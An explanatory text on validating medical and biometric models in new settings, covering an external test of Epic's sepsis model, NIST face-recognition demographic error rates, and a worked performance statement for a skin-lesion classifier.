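### How hospitals check a model on their own patients

A hospital often has labelled data before it starts using a model, in the records of past patients whose diagnoses it knows. It can run the model on those records and compare the results with the diagnoses, without affecting anyone's care.

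In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model sold by the health records company Epic on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a simple statistical model rather than a neural network, but moving it between hospitals raises the same problem. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems.

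The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that its developer had reported. At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues used, it produced these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

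Epic's sepsis model found 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues used their own definition of sepsis, which may explain part of the difference from the developer's figures. A hospital that had relied on those figures would still have badly overestimated the model's performance. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use.

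Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when the study came out. A check like this one needs no new diagnoses, but many hospitals still don't do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. The survey counted any local evaluation, so it does not show how thorough these tests were.

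Testing a model on old records shows only how it would have performed in the past, and the records may lack the inputs a new model requires. A clinic that has never photographed its patients' lesions, for example, has no images to test a classifier on. It has to run the classifier on new patients for a while instead, without using the results in their care.

Once a device is in use, the labels for checking it usually come from the hospital's normal work. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares the output of imaging software with radiologists' reports. These labels take little extra work to collect, but they are not independent of the software, because a radiologist who has seen its answer may repeat its mistake. Suppose a network misses 20 of 100 lung nodules and the radiologist, reassured by its answer, overlooks 10 of those 20. The reports then list 90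 nodules, and the network found 80 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 89% instead of 80%.

Label-free estimates are available outside research through tools such as NannyML, an open-source program that estimates a classifier's performance from its corrected probabilities while the true outcomes are still unknown. There is little published evidence that hospitals base decisions on such estimates. Caution is reasonable for sensitivity, because even MOVAL's estimate was off by 23 points on skin lesions. Using the estimates as an alarm is safer. If the estimate drops suddenly after a scanner update, the hospital can have doctors check a sample of cases that week instead of waiting for its annual review.

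### Face recognition

Biometric systems recognise people from physical traits such as faces or fingerprints. They can make two kinds of error, a false match, where the system treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match, where it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. The consequences depend on how the system is used. A false non-match at a border gate sends a traveller to a human officer, while a false match against a police watchlist can lead to police stopping an innocent person.

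The AI Act lists remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits as high-risk uses, so these will have to meet its requirements from 2 December 2027. The list leaves out systems that only confirm people are who they say they are, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets requirements for estimating and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies across demographic groups. Skin-lesion classifiers and pedestrian detectors have no such standard. ISO/IEC 19795-10 includes guidance on how testers should assign people to groups and on the use of measured traits such as skin tone. It does not set a maximum acceptable difference between groups.

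The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from developers around the world and publishes results for each product. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million images. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. NIST has continued to report error rates by sex, age and region of birth.

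To compare products, NIST has proposed dividing the highest false match rate of any group by the geometric mean of the rates for all groups. If four groups have rates of 1, 1, 2 and 8 in 100,000, the geometric mean is

(1 × 1 × 2 × 8)^(1/4) = 2,

and the ratio is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Dividing by the lowest rate would give 8, but that figure depends heavily on a group with hardly any errors. If the first group's rate were 0.01 instead of 1, dividing by the lowest rate would give 800, while NIST's ratio would rise to about 13. Like the ratio of miss rates for pedestrian detectors, it can favour a product that makes more errors in every group.

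Results for each group also make it possible to predict performance in a new place. Suppose that police compare 50,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist of 500 people, which makes 25 million comparisons. The false match rate is 1 in 10 million for group A and 8 in 10 million for group B. In a district where 10% of passers-by belong to group B, the expected number of false alarms per day is

0.90 × 2.5 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.25 + 2 = 4.25.

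In a district where 60% belong to group B, it is

0.40 × 2.5 + 0.60 × 20 = 1 + 12 = 13.

The police could make this prediction from census figures without labelling a single face. They would have to assume that each group's rate stays the same with the new cameras and the actual watchlist. The assumption about the watchlist is doubtful, because false matches are more common between people of the same sex, age and ethnicity. If most people on the list are young men from group B, other young men from that group will trigger false alarms more often than the group's average rate suggests. The police can check this before using the system by having volunteers who are not on the list walk past the cameras. Any match is then false, so labelling takes almost no work.

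### A statement for a new clinic

The following invented example applies these rules to a clinic that wants to buy a skin-lesion classifier. The provider tested the classifier at three hospitals, on 400 melanomas and 3,600 benign lesions. Some of the photographs came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light, and the rest from phones:

| Camera | Melanomas found | Benign lesions cleared |
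|---|---|---|
| Dermatoscope | 264 of 300 (88%) | 2,214 of 2,700 (82%) |
| Phone | 76 of 100 (76%) | 666 of 900 (74%) |
| Both | 340 of 400 (85%) | 2,880 of 3,600 (80%) |

The new clinic takes 60% of its photographs with phones, compared with 25% in the test. If the mix is the same for melanomas and benign lesions, the context method predicts

sensitivity: 0.40 × 88% + 0.60 × 76% = 35.2% + 45.6% = 80.8%

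specificity: 0.40 × 82% + 0.60 × 74% = 32.8% + 44.4% = 77.2%.

In the clinic's records, 2% of the lesions examined are melanomas, compared with 10% in the test. Of every 1,000 lesions, the classifier should therefore flag about 16 of the 20 melanomas and 223 of the 980 benign lesions. About one in 15 flagged lesions will be a melanoma, compared with one in three in the test.

The provider could then give the clinic this statement:

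| Status | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Sensitivity 85% (margin of error 3.5 points), specificity 80% (1.3 points) | 4,000 diagnosed lesions at three other hospitals |
| Measured | On darker skin, 12 of 16 melanomas found (75%, with a 95% range of 48% to 93%) | The same test |
| Predicted | Sensitivity 81%, specificity 77%, one alarm in 15 correct | The clinic's camera mix and melanoma rate, assuming unchanged results for each camera |
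| Predicted | At two earlier clinics, predicted sensitivity was 3 and 7 points too high | Comparison with later diagnoses |
| Unknown | Sensitivity on palms, soles and under nails | No such lesions in the test |
| Unknown | Sensitivity on darker skin at this clinic | Too few melanomas to predict it |
| Unknown | How the clinic's doctors will act on the alarms | Nobody has tested this |

The predicted sensitivity has a margin of error of about five points because of chance variation in the test. The record from earlier clinics is more informative because it includes errors from changes the provider did not foresee. Both errors were in the same direction, so the clinic should plan for a sensitivity below 81%.

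The unknown entries can still limit the prediction. If 5% of the clinic's melanomas are on palms or soles or under nails, the overall sensitivity lies between 0.95 × 80.8% = 77% and 77% + 5% = 82%, provided that the prediction holds for the rest. But a much larger share of melanomas occur in these places on dark skin than on light skin. For darker-skinned patients the share might be 50%, which would widen the range to about 40% to 90% even if the classifier were otherwise equally good on all skin tones.

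Under Article 13, the provider must give every buyer general instructions, so a statement for one clinic would go further than the Act requires. The provider could produce it with little effort, because the clinic would need to supply only its camera mix and melanoma rate.

The clinic can start checking specificity almost at once. About 392 of its first 400 lesions will be benign, enough to measure specificity to within about four points if doctors confirm the diagnoses. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure because the clinic will see only about 40 melanomas among 2,000 lesions a year. After the first year, its estimate would still have a margin of error of 12 points. Ten clinics with similar cameras and patients could reduce that margin to about four points in a year by pooling their counts.
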